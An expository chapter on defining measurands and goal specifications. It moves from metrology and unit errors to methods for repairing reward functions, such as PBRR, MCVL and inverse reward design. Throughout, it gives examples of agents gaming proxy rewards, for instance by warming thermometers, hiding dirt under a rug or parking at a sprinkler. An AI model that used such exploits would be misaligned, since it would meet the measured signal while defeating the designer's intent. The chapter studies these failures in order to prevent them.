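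### What "room temperature" leaves open

According to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a complete description of a measurand would take an infinite amount of information. How much is enough depends on the accuracy required. The temperature and air pressure must be specified when measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre, but not to the nearest millimetre.

The missing detail produces definitional uncertainty, which JCGM describes as the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand. A better thermometer can't reduce it. Take the earlier room, with air at 18 °C by the floor and 23 °C by the ceiling, and suppose it is 2.5 m high and warms evenly in between. If the instruction doesn't mention height and every height is an equally good interpretation, the standard deviation of the possible values is

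$$u_{\text{def}} = \frac{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}{\sqrt{12}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 1.4\ \text{°C}$$

Specifying the height to within 5 cm either way reduces this to 0.06 °C.

A designer who wanted a proper measurand might rewrite "keep the room at 20 °C" as "the air temperature must be within 0.5 °C of 20 °C whenever the door and windows are closed." The designer would also specify that the temperature is on the International Temperature Scale of 1990 and is averaged over the last ten minutes and over the volume of air between 0.1 and 1.7 m above the floor.

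| Clause | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature of the air | Excludes the walls, and the average of air and walls | Whether the air inside an open wardrobe counts |
| Between 0.1 and 1.7 m above the floor | Gives 19.8 °C in the room above, instead of anything from 18 to 23 | Whether the floor is the boards or the top of a 2 cm carpet (0.04 °C) |
| Averaged by volume | Excludes an average by mass, which is 0.003 °C lower because cool air is denser | How finely to divide the space |
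| Over the last ten minutes | A brief draught hardly counts | What applies in the first ten minutes |
| The scale of 1990 | Which temperature counts as 20 °C | Very little, since it differs from thermodynamic temperature by only a few thousandths of a degree here |
| Within 0.5 °C | How large an error is acceptable | Whether a result of 20.4 °C with an uncertainty of 0.2 °C passes |
| Door and windows closed | Nobody has to heat the room while airing it | Whether a door that is ajar is closed |

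Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. The carpet makes a difference of 0.04 °C, less than a tenth of the tolerance. JCGM asks only that the measurand have a single value for all practical purposes. Similarly, a designer can ignore a rival interpretation that never changes which action is best. The door matters more, because the whole requirement no longer applies if "ajar" counts as "open".

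The right definition also depends on its purpose. JCGM (2020), in a guide to measurement models, considers the diameter of a machined part whose cross-section is slightly lobed rather than round. If the part is a piston that has to fit inside a cylinder, the measurand is the diameter of the smallest circle that encloses the cross-section. If the part is the cylinder, the measurand is the diameter of the largest circle that fits inside. The word "diameter" alone could mean either, and the part's use determines which one the engineer needs. Similarly, "the temperature of the air" in the first clause is precise, but a designer concerned with comfort should probably replace it with an average of air and wall temperatures.

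JCGM's guide to uncertainty warns that different laboratories can get different results for nominally the same quantity if it is poorly specified. A designer could test a definition by giving it to two engineers who can't confer and asking each to measure the same room.

### From a reading to a result

Once there is a measurand, someone has to connect it to a reading. Metrologists do this with a measurement model, a formula that gives the measurand in terms of quantities one can measure or estimate. For the thermometer in the old house, rearranging the earlier formula for the bead gives

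$$T_{\text{air}} = T_{\text{bead}} + r\,(T_{\text{bead}} - T_{\text{walls}}), \qquad r = \frac{h_r}{h_c}$$

where $r$ compares how readily the bead exchanges heat with the walls and with the air. With the bead at 19 °C, the walls at 16 °C and $r = 1$, the air is at 22 °C. A controller with this formula and a second sensor on the wall could therefore pursue the right quantity without anyone replacing the first thermometer.

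The correction has its own uncertainty. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, their contributions add as squares:

$$u^2(T_{\text{air}}) = (1+r)^2\,u^2(T_{\text{bead}}) + r^2\,u^2(T_{\text{walls}}) + (T_{\text{bead}} - T_{\text{walls}})^2\,u^2(r)$$

If the standard uncertainties are 0.1 °C for the bead, 0.5 °C for the walls and 0.1 for $r$, the result is uncertain by about 0.6 °C, which is more than the tolerance. A polished shield that lowers $r$ to 0.1, with an uncertainty of 0.01, reduces the uncertainty in the result to about 0.13 °C.

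Calibration, which JCGM defines as a two-step process, connects an instrument's reading to the unit. A technician first compares the instrument's indications with known values from a measurement standard, then uses the comparison to work out how to convert later indications into results. The standard must also be calibrated, as must the one it was compared with. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference such as the definition of the unit. Traceability is why 20 °C measured in Lisbon is the same temperature as 20 °C measured in Oslo.

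JCGM notes that traceability doesn't guarantee that a measurement is free of mistakes or that its uncertainty is small enough for the purpose. A thermometer's calibration usually concerns the temperature of its bead. If cleaners move the thermometer to a sunny windowsill, its certificate remains valid, but the controller that relies on it heats the wrong room or fails to heat the right one.

### Redefining the kilogram and the kelvin

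In 2019 metrologists changed the definitions of several units while trying to keep the units themselves the same. The kilogram had been the mass of a metal cylinder, the international prototype, since 1889. The kelvin had been 1/273.16 of the temperature of water's triple point, at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist.

Both definitions relied on samples, like the stick in Kripke's example of the metre. If the prototype picked up dirt, everything else became slightly lighter in kilograms. A check in 2014 found that the working standards used to pass on the unit had drifted from the prototype by 35 micrograms. Samples of water vary in their impurities and mix of isotopes, so their triple points differ slightly.

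The General Conference on Weights and Measures, in a resolution of CGPM (2018), replaced the samples with constants of nature. It fixed the Planck constant $h$ at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s and the Boltzmann constant $k$ at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ J/K. A joule second is a kilogram square metre per second, so once other constants have fixed the metre and the second, a number for $h$ also fixes the kilogram:

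$$1\ \text{kg} = \frac{h}{6.62607015\times10^{-34}}\ \text{m}^{-2}\,\text{s}, \qquad 1\ \text{K} = \frac{1.380649\times10^{-23}\ \text{J}}{k}$$

To keep the kilogram the same size, laboratories first measured $h$ using the old kilogram. Some balanced a weight against an electromagnetic force, and others estimated the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. The committee responsible for mass required at least three independent experiments, including both methods, to agree with uncertainties no greater than five parts in a hundred million. Two of the most precise results differed by four times their combined uncertainty, so the group that set the final value multiplied every uncertainty by 1.7.

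On 20 May 2019, the day of the change, the prototype still had a mass of 1 kg, but with an uncertainty of one part in a hundred million, or 10 micrograms. The triple point of water was still 273.16 K, to within about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Experiments could now show that these values were wrong, which had been impossible while they were fixed by definition.

A strict description theorist might say that the 2019 redefinition gave "kilogram" a new referent. If so, the new referent was too close to the old one to affect a machine that fills one-kilogram bags of flour. The planners of this rebinding had an advantage over de Blanc's agent in the corridor, because they could compare the old and new definitions experimentally before giving up the old one. But they preserved the unit, which doesn't settle which quantity "mass" refers to. Proper mass and relativistic mass are both measured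 in kilograms, so "increase the mass of the water by 1 kg" is as indeterminate as it was before 2019.

### Testing a thermometer without a better one

The first people to build thermometers had no standard to calibrate them against. Hasok Chang, who wrote a history of the thermometer, calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). To infer a temperature $X$ from something visible, such as the height $Y$ of a mercury column, one needs a law $X = f(Y)$. Testing that law means comparing $Y$ with known values of $X$, which already requires a thermometer.

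In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, so the best thermometer would be the one that read closest to 50. The mercury thermometer did. But the test assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and De Luc couldn't check that without a thermometer he already knew to be accurate. His assumption was very nearly right, since the mixture would be at about 50.05 °C according to modern tables.

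In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a test that assumed less. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, all thermometers of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when they contained different amounts of air, so Regnault preferred air thermometers. His test could rule out bad thermometers but couldn't prove that good ones were correct, because instruments can share an error, as the two thermometers in the old house do.

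On Chang's account, scientists get around this problem by using an imperfect standard to build a better one, which then corrects the first. People's sense of warmth was good enough to show that early thermometers were roughly right, and the thermometers then showed that the sense of warmth is unreliable. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and experimenters used that theory to correct the readings of the gas thermometers their experiments had relied on. The process is circular but still informative, because the instruments could have disagreed at each stage.

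This is somewhat reassuring for a designer with an imperfect definition, but it took more than a century and depended on people being willing to revise their standards. A machine with a fixed reward has no reason to correct that reward.

### Numbers that lose their units

Some failures involve no philosophical difficulty. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because two programs used different units. A program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each small thruster firing in pound-force seconds, although the specification called for newton seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software that used these figures underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The errors accumulated during the nine-month flight, and the spacecraft passed about 57 km above Mars instead of the planned 226 km. Engineers estimated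 that it couldn't have survived below about 80 km.

For an impulse of one pound-force second, the file contained 1, but the designers of the navigation software would have expected 4.45. This is a reference failure, even though the specification defined the quantity correctly. The people who wrote the program didn't follow the definition, and nothing in the file showed that.

Programming languages can catch some of these errors by making the unit part of a variable's type, the label that determines which operations are allowed. One method records the powers of the base units. Impulse is kg¹ m¹ s⁻¹ and force is kg¹ m¹ s⁻², so a checker will reject a line that adds one to the other. This check would have missed the orbiter's error, because newton seconds and pound-force seconds have the same powers. A checker has to track the units themselves to tell them apart, as F# can. But F# discards the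 units after checking the program, and the orbiter's number passed from one program to another in a file. Catching the error there would have required the file to include the unit as well.

Ore, Elbaum and Detweiler (2017), in *Dimensional inconsistencies in code and ROS messages*, measured how often such mistakes occur in robot code. They searched 5.9 million lines of code that used the Robot Operating System, a popular collection of robot software, and found inconsistent units in 211 of 3,484 projects, or 6 percent. In three quarters of the inconsistencies, a variable held quantities with different units at different points in the program. More than half involved a standard message for a robot's linear and angular velocity, which programmers had used for other purposes. Their companion study found inconsistencies in 11 percent of 213 systems.

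These figures count inconsistencies, not accidents, and some of the programs probably worked anyway. The tool could recognise only units it traced back to standard messages, so it would have missed others. Asking programmers to label every variable isn't an easy remedy, because when Ore and colleagues tested this in a later experiment, people chose the right unit only about half the time.

Even perfect unit checking cannot distinguish between quantities that share a unit. Torque and energy can both be expressed in newton metres, and the air, the walls and the bead all have temperatures in degrees Celsius. A `room_temp` variable connected to the thermometer above the radiator would pass every unit check.

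### Theories and optimisers

A careful definition of a measurand relies on a theory. The engineer of 1790 could have specified the density of caloric in the air between 0.1 and 1.7 m above the floor, averaged over ten minutes, and the extra detail wouldn't have given "caloric" a referent. The modern version assumes that air has a temperature at each point, which is true of a living room but not of a nearly empty vacuum chamber. JCGM's guide to models advises using a model only within the ranges where it has been checked, much as Rivat limits reference to a theory's range. The formula for the bead holds only when the temperature differences are small, so it no longer applies when a robot shines a hot lamp on the thermometer.

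The robot also breaks an assumption behind the stated uncertainty. A metrologist estimates the effects of draughts, cold walls and electrical noise, which normally don't depend on what reading anyone wants, but can when a robot is rewarded for the reading. If an unusual draught can bring the reading to 20 °C, the reward favours producing it every day, and an uncertainty of 0.13 °C calculated for ordinary rooms no longer applies.

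A machine that blows warm air over the sensors produces the required readings without bringing the measurand to the required value, which is the same reference failure as warming the bead with a lamp. The machine could instead keep the whole room at 10 °C for five minutes and at 30 °C for the next five. The ten-minute average would then be 20 °C at the end of each cycle, as the definition requires, so the problem would be that the definition was a bad goal.

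Metrologists have experience with people who profit from a false reading. Inspectors test petrol pumps and shop scales against their own standards and seal them. A seal stops a shopkeeper from adjusting the scale, but not from resting a thumb on the pan.

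## Repairing and hedging a goal specification

A designer with a well-defined measurand still has to turn it into a goal that a machine can pursue, and may discover mistakes only after the machine has acted on them. The designer can make the goal more exact beforehand, correct it afterwards, or leave its meaning partly open and have the machine act cautiously or ask for clarification.

### Writing the task in temporal logic

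Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold and when. It combines "and" ($\wedge$), "or" and "not" with operators for time. $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means something holds at some moment between times $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ means it holds throughout that interval. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) specifies robot tasks in such formulas, with predicates such as "on" for one object resting on another.

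Take the instruction "the red block ends on the wooden block and no other block moves". If each attempt lasts $T$ seconds, one could write it as

$$\mathbf{G}_{[T-2,\,T]}\;\text{on}(\text{red}, \text{wood}) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{b \,\ne\, \text{red}} \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,T]}\;\text{still}(b)$$

The red block must be on the wooden one throughout the last two seconds, and every other block must stay where it started. To write the formula, the designer must make decisions that the English leaves open. If the first part used $\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}$, a block that landed and then fell off would count as a success. The second part covers the wooden block too and rules out picking up a block and putting it back.

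*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari et al., 2026) uses signal temporal logic, in which each predicate has a margin that is positive when the predicate is true and negative when it is false. For "still", the margin could be 5 mm minus the distance the block has moved. "And" and $\mathbf{G}$ take the smallest margin, while "or" and $\mathbf{F}$ take the largest. If the red block rests on the wooden one with 4 mm to spare but another block has shifted by 8 mm, the whole formula has the value $\min(4,\, 5-8) = -3$, which means the attempt fails by 3 mm, and a robot can train on this value.

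The logic is exact once a rule has determined which predicates are true. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) calls this rule a labelling function, which maps each state of the robot to the set of predicates true in that state. If the labelling function computes "on" from the height of the wrong face of a brick, a robot can satisfy the formula and still fail at the task.

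An instruction in English needs an extra link, from its words to the system's predicates. *GinSign* (2025) divides the translation into three steps. A program finds the phrases that state conditions, writes a formula with placeholders for them, and matches each placeholder to an existing predicate. This last step is called grounding, but it connects words only to names in a program. Something else has to connect those names to the blocks.

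In Atasever and colleagues' method, a network that handles both images and text converts a video of the task into formulas, using a fixed vocabulary of eleven predicates for handling objects. The network may not choose any numbers. Instead, the method uses 70 percent of the robot's successful attempts to set thresholds, such as how close counts as "near", and the other 30 percent to discard formulas that don't fit successful behaviour. Over four tasks, robots trained this way met the goal at some point in 85.8 percent of attempts and at the end in 67.0 percent, compared with 81.5 and 59.5 percent for robots trained with the tasks' existing hand-written rewards. The drop from 85.8 to 67.0 percent shows how much can depend on the choice between $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{G}$.

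If the video shows something important that the vocabulary can't express, the network must report a missing concept instead of inventing a predicate. This exposes one kind of term that refers to nothing. A predicate fitted to the wrong quantity is harder to notice. For example, if the brick stays right way up in every successful attempt, its bottom face and its lowest point are at the same height, so both quantities fit the data equally well.

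Cameras add their own errors. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) tested how well different models describe photographs of stacked blocks. On this small test, their scores for relations between blocks ranged from 0.264 to a perfect 1.000. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that a model judged predicates correctly 86.7 percent of the time on one robot and 98.5 percent on another. On the first robot, it always judged four of the six predicates correctly, but it was right about the other two only 60 percent of the time. A single wrong predicate can make a plan fail, and $\mathbf{G}$ is especially demanding because it requires a correct reading at every check. With six predicates, 20 checks and independent errors, a model with 98.5 percent accuracy would get every reading right only $0.985^{120} \approx 16$ percent of the time. Real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the true figure would probably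 be higher.

### Correcting a reward with comparisons

Often a designer already has a reward that mostly works. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose keeping it and learning a correction $g$ from people's preferences. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, which can be a mediocre one. It repeats four steps:

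1. Train a policy on the hand-written reward plus $g$, which starts at zero.
2. Record $k$ attempts by this policy and $k$ by the reference policy.
3. Have a person choose the better attempt in each of the $k^2$ pairs.
4. Fit $g$ to all the choices made so far.

The fitting step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} \;+\; \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

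where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to attempt $\tau$. The first term makes the corrected reward agree with the person's choices. The second discourages changes to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly. For example, if the original reward gives 10 to a bad attempt and 6 to a good one, the correction could raise the good attempt or lower the bad one. The third term favours lowering the bad one, because hand-written rewards more often go wrong by overvaluing something. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the preferences can eventually override these assumptions.

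Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Fault in the hand-written reward | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Blocks the slip road so that no more cars can join |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
| Diabetes | Rewards low treatment costs, not health | Saves money at the patient's expense |
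| Tomato garden | Counts tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

Only the garden example is clearly a reference failure. Its designer would say that fewer tomatoes were watered than the variable indicates, whereas the designer of the traffic reward would agree that the average speed was high.

After two corrections, PBRR was far ahead of five other methods in three of the four environments and level with the best of them in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every method in every environment and had outperformed its own reference policy. The garden shows why the other methods struggled. One learned a reward from comparisons alone. After 1,800 comparisons, that reward favored standing on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one square. Another method learned a correction but had no reference policy. Its data came mostly from trips to the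 sprinkler, so it learned to value the three tomatoes on the way, and the agent never explored the rest of the garden.

However, a program made all the comparisons, using the true reward with some random error. It made 361 per round for traffic and the garden, 1,521 for diabetes and 6,241 for the pandemic, which would be a lot of work for a person. A person might also be fooled, because a judge who sees only that the tomatoes look watered will prefer the sprinkler, just as evaluators approved of the empty claw. The experiments therefore show that PBRR can repair a reward when the comparisons are reliable, but reliable comparisons are hard to get when the goal depends on a camera.

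The method also corrects scores but not what a variable refers to. In the Lego brick example, it would learn to penalise flipping, but the "height" variable would still refer to the height of the brick's bottom face. An agent that later stood the brick on end could earn the reward until someone compared that attempt with a real lift.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a simpler repair, a penalty for known exploits. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor gives the same reading for both. A robot trained on the sensor delivered none of the four pieces of dirt. A second robot, penalised for covering dirt and for ending an attempt while still carrying some, delivered two. The second robot also trained for longer and saw demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the improvement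 can't be attributed to the penalty alone. In this small world, the sensor's total gain equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalties, so the penalty measures the sensor's error exactly. That works because Osei built the world and knew every way to cheat in it.

### Judging new experience by current values

PBRR relies on a person to notice the problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method, MCVL, in which the agent itself checks each change to its values. The agent starts with a record of behaviour that contains no exploits and learns from it a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which estimates the total reward that will follow.

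When a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps, and then scores how each copy would behave:

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat q_n$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the reward that $R_\psi$ predicts for step $t$, $\hat q_n$ is what $Q_\theta$ estimates for everything from step $n$ on, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The score uses the agent's current reward model and value function, not the ones the copies have learned. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new attempt.

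Suppose the room robot has learned in rooms without a lamp. The first time it shines a lamp on the thermometer, it receives an unexpectedly high reward. A copy trained on this experience would spend its time aiming the lamp at the thermometer in a cold room. If the current reward model still predicts a low reward for a cold room, the copy scores badly under that model, and the robot discards the experience.

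Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three tasks with continuous movement. To each movement task they added a false source of reward:

| Task | Added exploit | Result on the real task | Training time, ordinary and with MCVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target | 50 points for holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps | Comparable to training on the true reward | 75 and 135 minutes |
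| Ant, a four-legged walker | A bonus for fast, heavy steps, as if they had overloaded a motion sensor | Comparable | 68 and 206 minutes |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | A bonus for running fast with its front close to the ground, where a speed sensor might fail | Slightly lower, within the margin of error | 65 and 272 minutes |

The results average ten runs. Random movement was enough for the initial record, because it almost never triggers these exploits.

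Opryshko and colleagues suspect that in HalfCheetah the agent sometimes rejected legitimate experience, or that restarting after each rejection held it back. They didn't measure either effect. In a gridworld experiment, rejecting too much did hurt a simpler agent. It discarded every experience with a surprising reward and never learned the best policy, because some of the surprises were useful. MCVL accepted a bonus in the same world when it was harmless.

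A control experiment makes the movement results less impressive. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial record and let the agent accept every experience. This agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three movement tasks. So learning the reward before any exploit appeared was mostly enough, without comparing two copies. The comparison mattered in one gridworld, where the agent with the frozen model learned the exploit and MCVL did not.

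MCVL preserves whatever the robot learned from the initial record, including mistakes. If the thermometer hung above the radiator from the start, the robot would learn to value that reading. If someone later moved the thermometer to a better place, the new rewards would be surprising, and the robot might reject them. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that MCVL wouldn't stop the boat in CoastRunners if the reward model had already learned to value the targets. They also tested MCVL in a tomato garden where an illusion makes every square look like a watered tomato. It worked there only when they supplied the right referent themselves, by giving the scoring step a model of the garden that tracked the real tomatoes.

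### Acting under several candidate referents

An agent can also treat its written goal as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced this approach. A designer writes a reward with weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$. The agent works out how likely it is that the designer really wanted a reward with weights $w$:

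$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, such as time spent on grass. $P(w)$ is the agent's initial estimate, $\beta$ is how competent the agent assumes the designer to be, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. A candidate is likely if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under that candidate in the environment the designer had in mind.

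In their main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, but the test map does. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the agent considers both. It chooses the route whose worst score under any likely reward is highest, which avoids the lava. In another version, two sensors identify the terrain and always agree in training. On the test map, some squares look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The agent goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

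The flask of water illustrates the drawback of such caution. Suppose the machine again must choose between accelerating the flask and adding 100 g of water, and it considers two readings of "mass". Regret is how far an act falls short of the best act under the reading that turns out to be right.

| Act | Gain in relativistic mass | Gain in proper mass | Worst case | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
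| Accelerate | 0.25 kg | 0 | 0 | 0.125 kg | 0.10 kg |
| Add water | 0.10 kg | 0.10 kg | 0.10 kg | 0.10 kg | 0.15 kg |

A machine that maximises the worst case adds water, which gives up 60 percent of the possible gain if the designer meant relativistic mass. A machine that minimises the largest regret accelerates the flask. So does one that maximises the probability-weighted average, as long as relativistic mass has a probability above 0.4. Such a probability makes sense for a modern designer, who may have meant either kind of mass. But on Field's view there is no fact about which one Newton meant, so the machine would have nothing to be uncertain about.

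The worst-case rule also depends on where each scale starts, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Suppose a programmer enters relativistic mass as a gain but proper mass as a total, which is 1 kg after accelerating and 1.1 kg after adding water. The worst cases become 0.25 for accelerating and 0.10 for adding water, so the machine now accelerates the flask. They addressed this by measuring every candidate from a common reference point. Typical behaviour in training worked best as that point.

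More recent work considers a much larger set of candidates. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the written one under a reference policy. They prove that a new policy improves on the reference policy by at least

$$r\,E - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2}$$

where $E$ is the new policy's average written reward and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies behave. The unit is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy, whose own average is zero. With $E = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of 0.46. A correlation of 0.3 gives $-0.65$, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. In their experiments, training against the worst candidate gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that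 only penalised departures from the reference policy.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and nobody has a principled way to choose $r$. A very broad set can also make the agent too cautious. To narrow it, Liu, Sun and Zheng tried allowing only weighted sums of known features. This helped, but the advantage shrank when the true reward included other features.

Another approach is to look for situations that separate the candidates. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for cheese. In their method, an adversary chooses mazes to maximize the mouse's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible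 score. The adversary therefore moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that ideal training of this kind prevents the error. Existing versions reduce it but don't always eliminate it. The method assumes that the reward is right in the unusual mazes, so it can teach an agent a distinction that its designer can measure, but it can't settle what a designer's word refers to.

All of these methods can fail without warning when the intended reading isn't among the candidates. Suppose the machine has to increase the mass of the water by any amount, and it can either heat the flask or fetch more water. Heating is easier, and it slightly increases both the relativistic mass and the proper mass of the whole. If those are the only candidates, the machine will heat the flask, since heating satisfies both. A designer who meant the summed rest masses of the particles, which is close to the amount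 of matter, will get hotter water but no more of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this limitation and the opposite one, that a cautious agent avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones, such as lava.

### Asking a person

When the best act depends on which candidate is correct, the machine can ask the designer. Suppose the two readings of "mass" are equally likely. If the machine learns which one the designer meant, it gains either 0.25 or 0.10 kg, an average of 0.175 kg. Without asking, the best average is 0.125 kg, so asking adds 0.05 kg on average. In the heating example, asking seems to add nothing, because the same act is best under both candidates.

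In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot scores each behaviour it could perform by how well the outcome would fit the instruction. If several remain possible, it asks a single question that lists them. Sometimes a robot can resolve its uncertainty by looking, without asking. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) describes a planner that gathers more information when unsure about a predicate that matters to the plan.

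Systems have become fairly good at detecting when they need to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a software agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95 percent of the time. More questions don't always help. *PACT* (2026) tested assistants that work with people over several days. The one that asked most often was very accurate, but another asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. Two trained assistants were also accurate and asked less.

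The questions also have to be easy to answer, because errors accumulate. Three yes-or-no questions can single out one of eight blocks, but if a person gets each answer wrong one time in ten, the robot will identify the right block only 73 percent of the time. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose questions by how many objects an answer would rule out and how easily a person could answer. In a test with 120 scenes, their robot identified the right object in 88.5 percent of cases.

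Asking which block someone means is easier than asking which quantity they mean. Few people who want more water in a flask could say whether they mean proper or relativistic mass, but anyone could say whether hotter water would do. To ask the second question, the machine must translate its candidate quantities into outcomes the person cares about. It must also know whose answer counts, which leads back to the problem of identifying its programmers.

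The table below compares these methods with two from earlier sections (the re-rendered reward and the measurand with unit checks). Most of them do little about a term like "caloric", because they depend on there being a right quantity to find.

| Method | Wrong referent | No referent | Indeterminate referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Misses a predicate tied to the wrong quantity | Can reveal a concept missing from the vocabulary | Settles timing, but not what the predicates mean |
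| Measurand and unit checks | Catch wrong units and help correct readings | No help if the theory behind the definition is false | Narrow the range of readings |
| Re-rendered reward | Removes credit for moving the wrong object | No help | No help, since someone must name the object first |
| PBRR | Lowers the score of errors that a judge can see | No help | Follows the judge in the cases compared |
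| Penalties for known exploits | Work for errors that someone has listed | No help | No help |
| MCVL | Resists a later change to the wrong quantity, but keeps an early mistake | No help | Tends to keep the reading it learned first |
| Several candidate referents | Helps if the right quantity is a candidate | No help | Finds an act that is acceptable on every listed reading |
| Asking a person | Helps if the machine has a reason to doubt its reading | The person can reword the goal | Settles the matter if the person has an answer |
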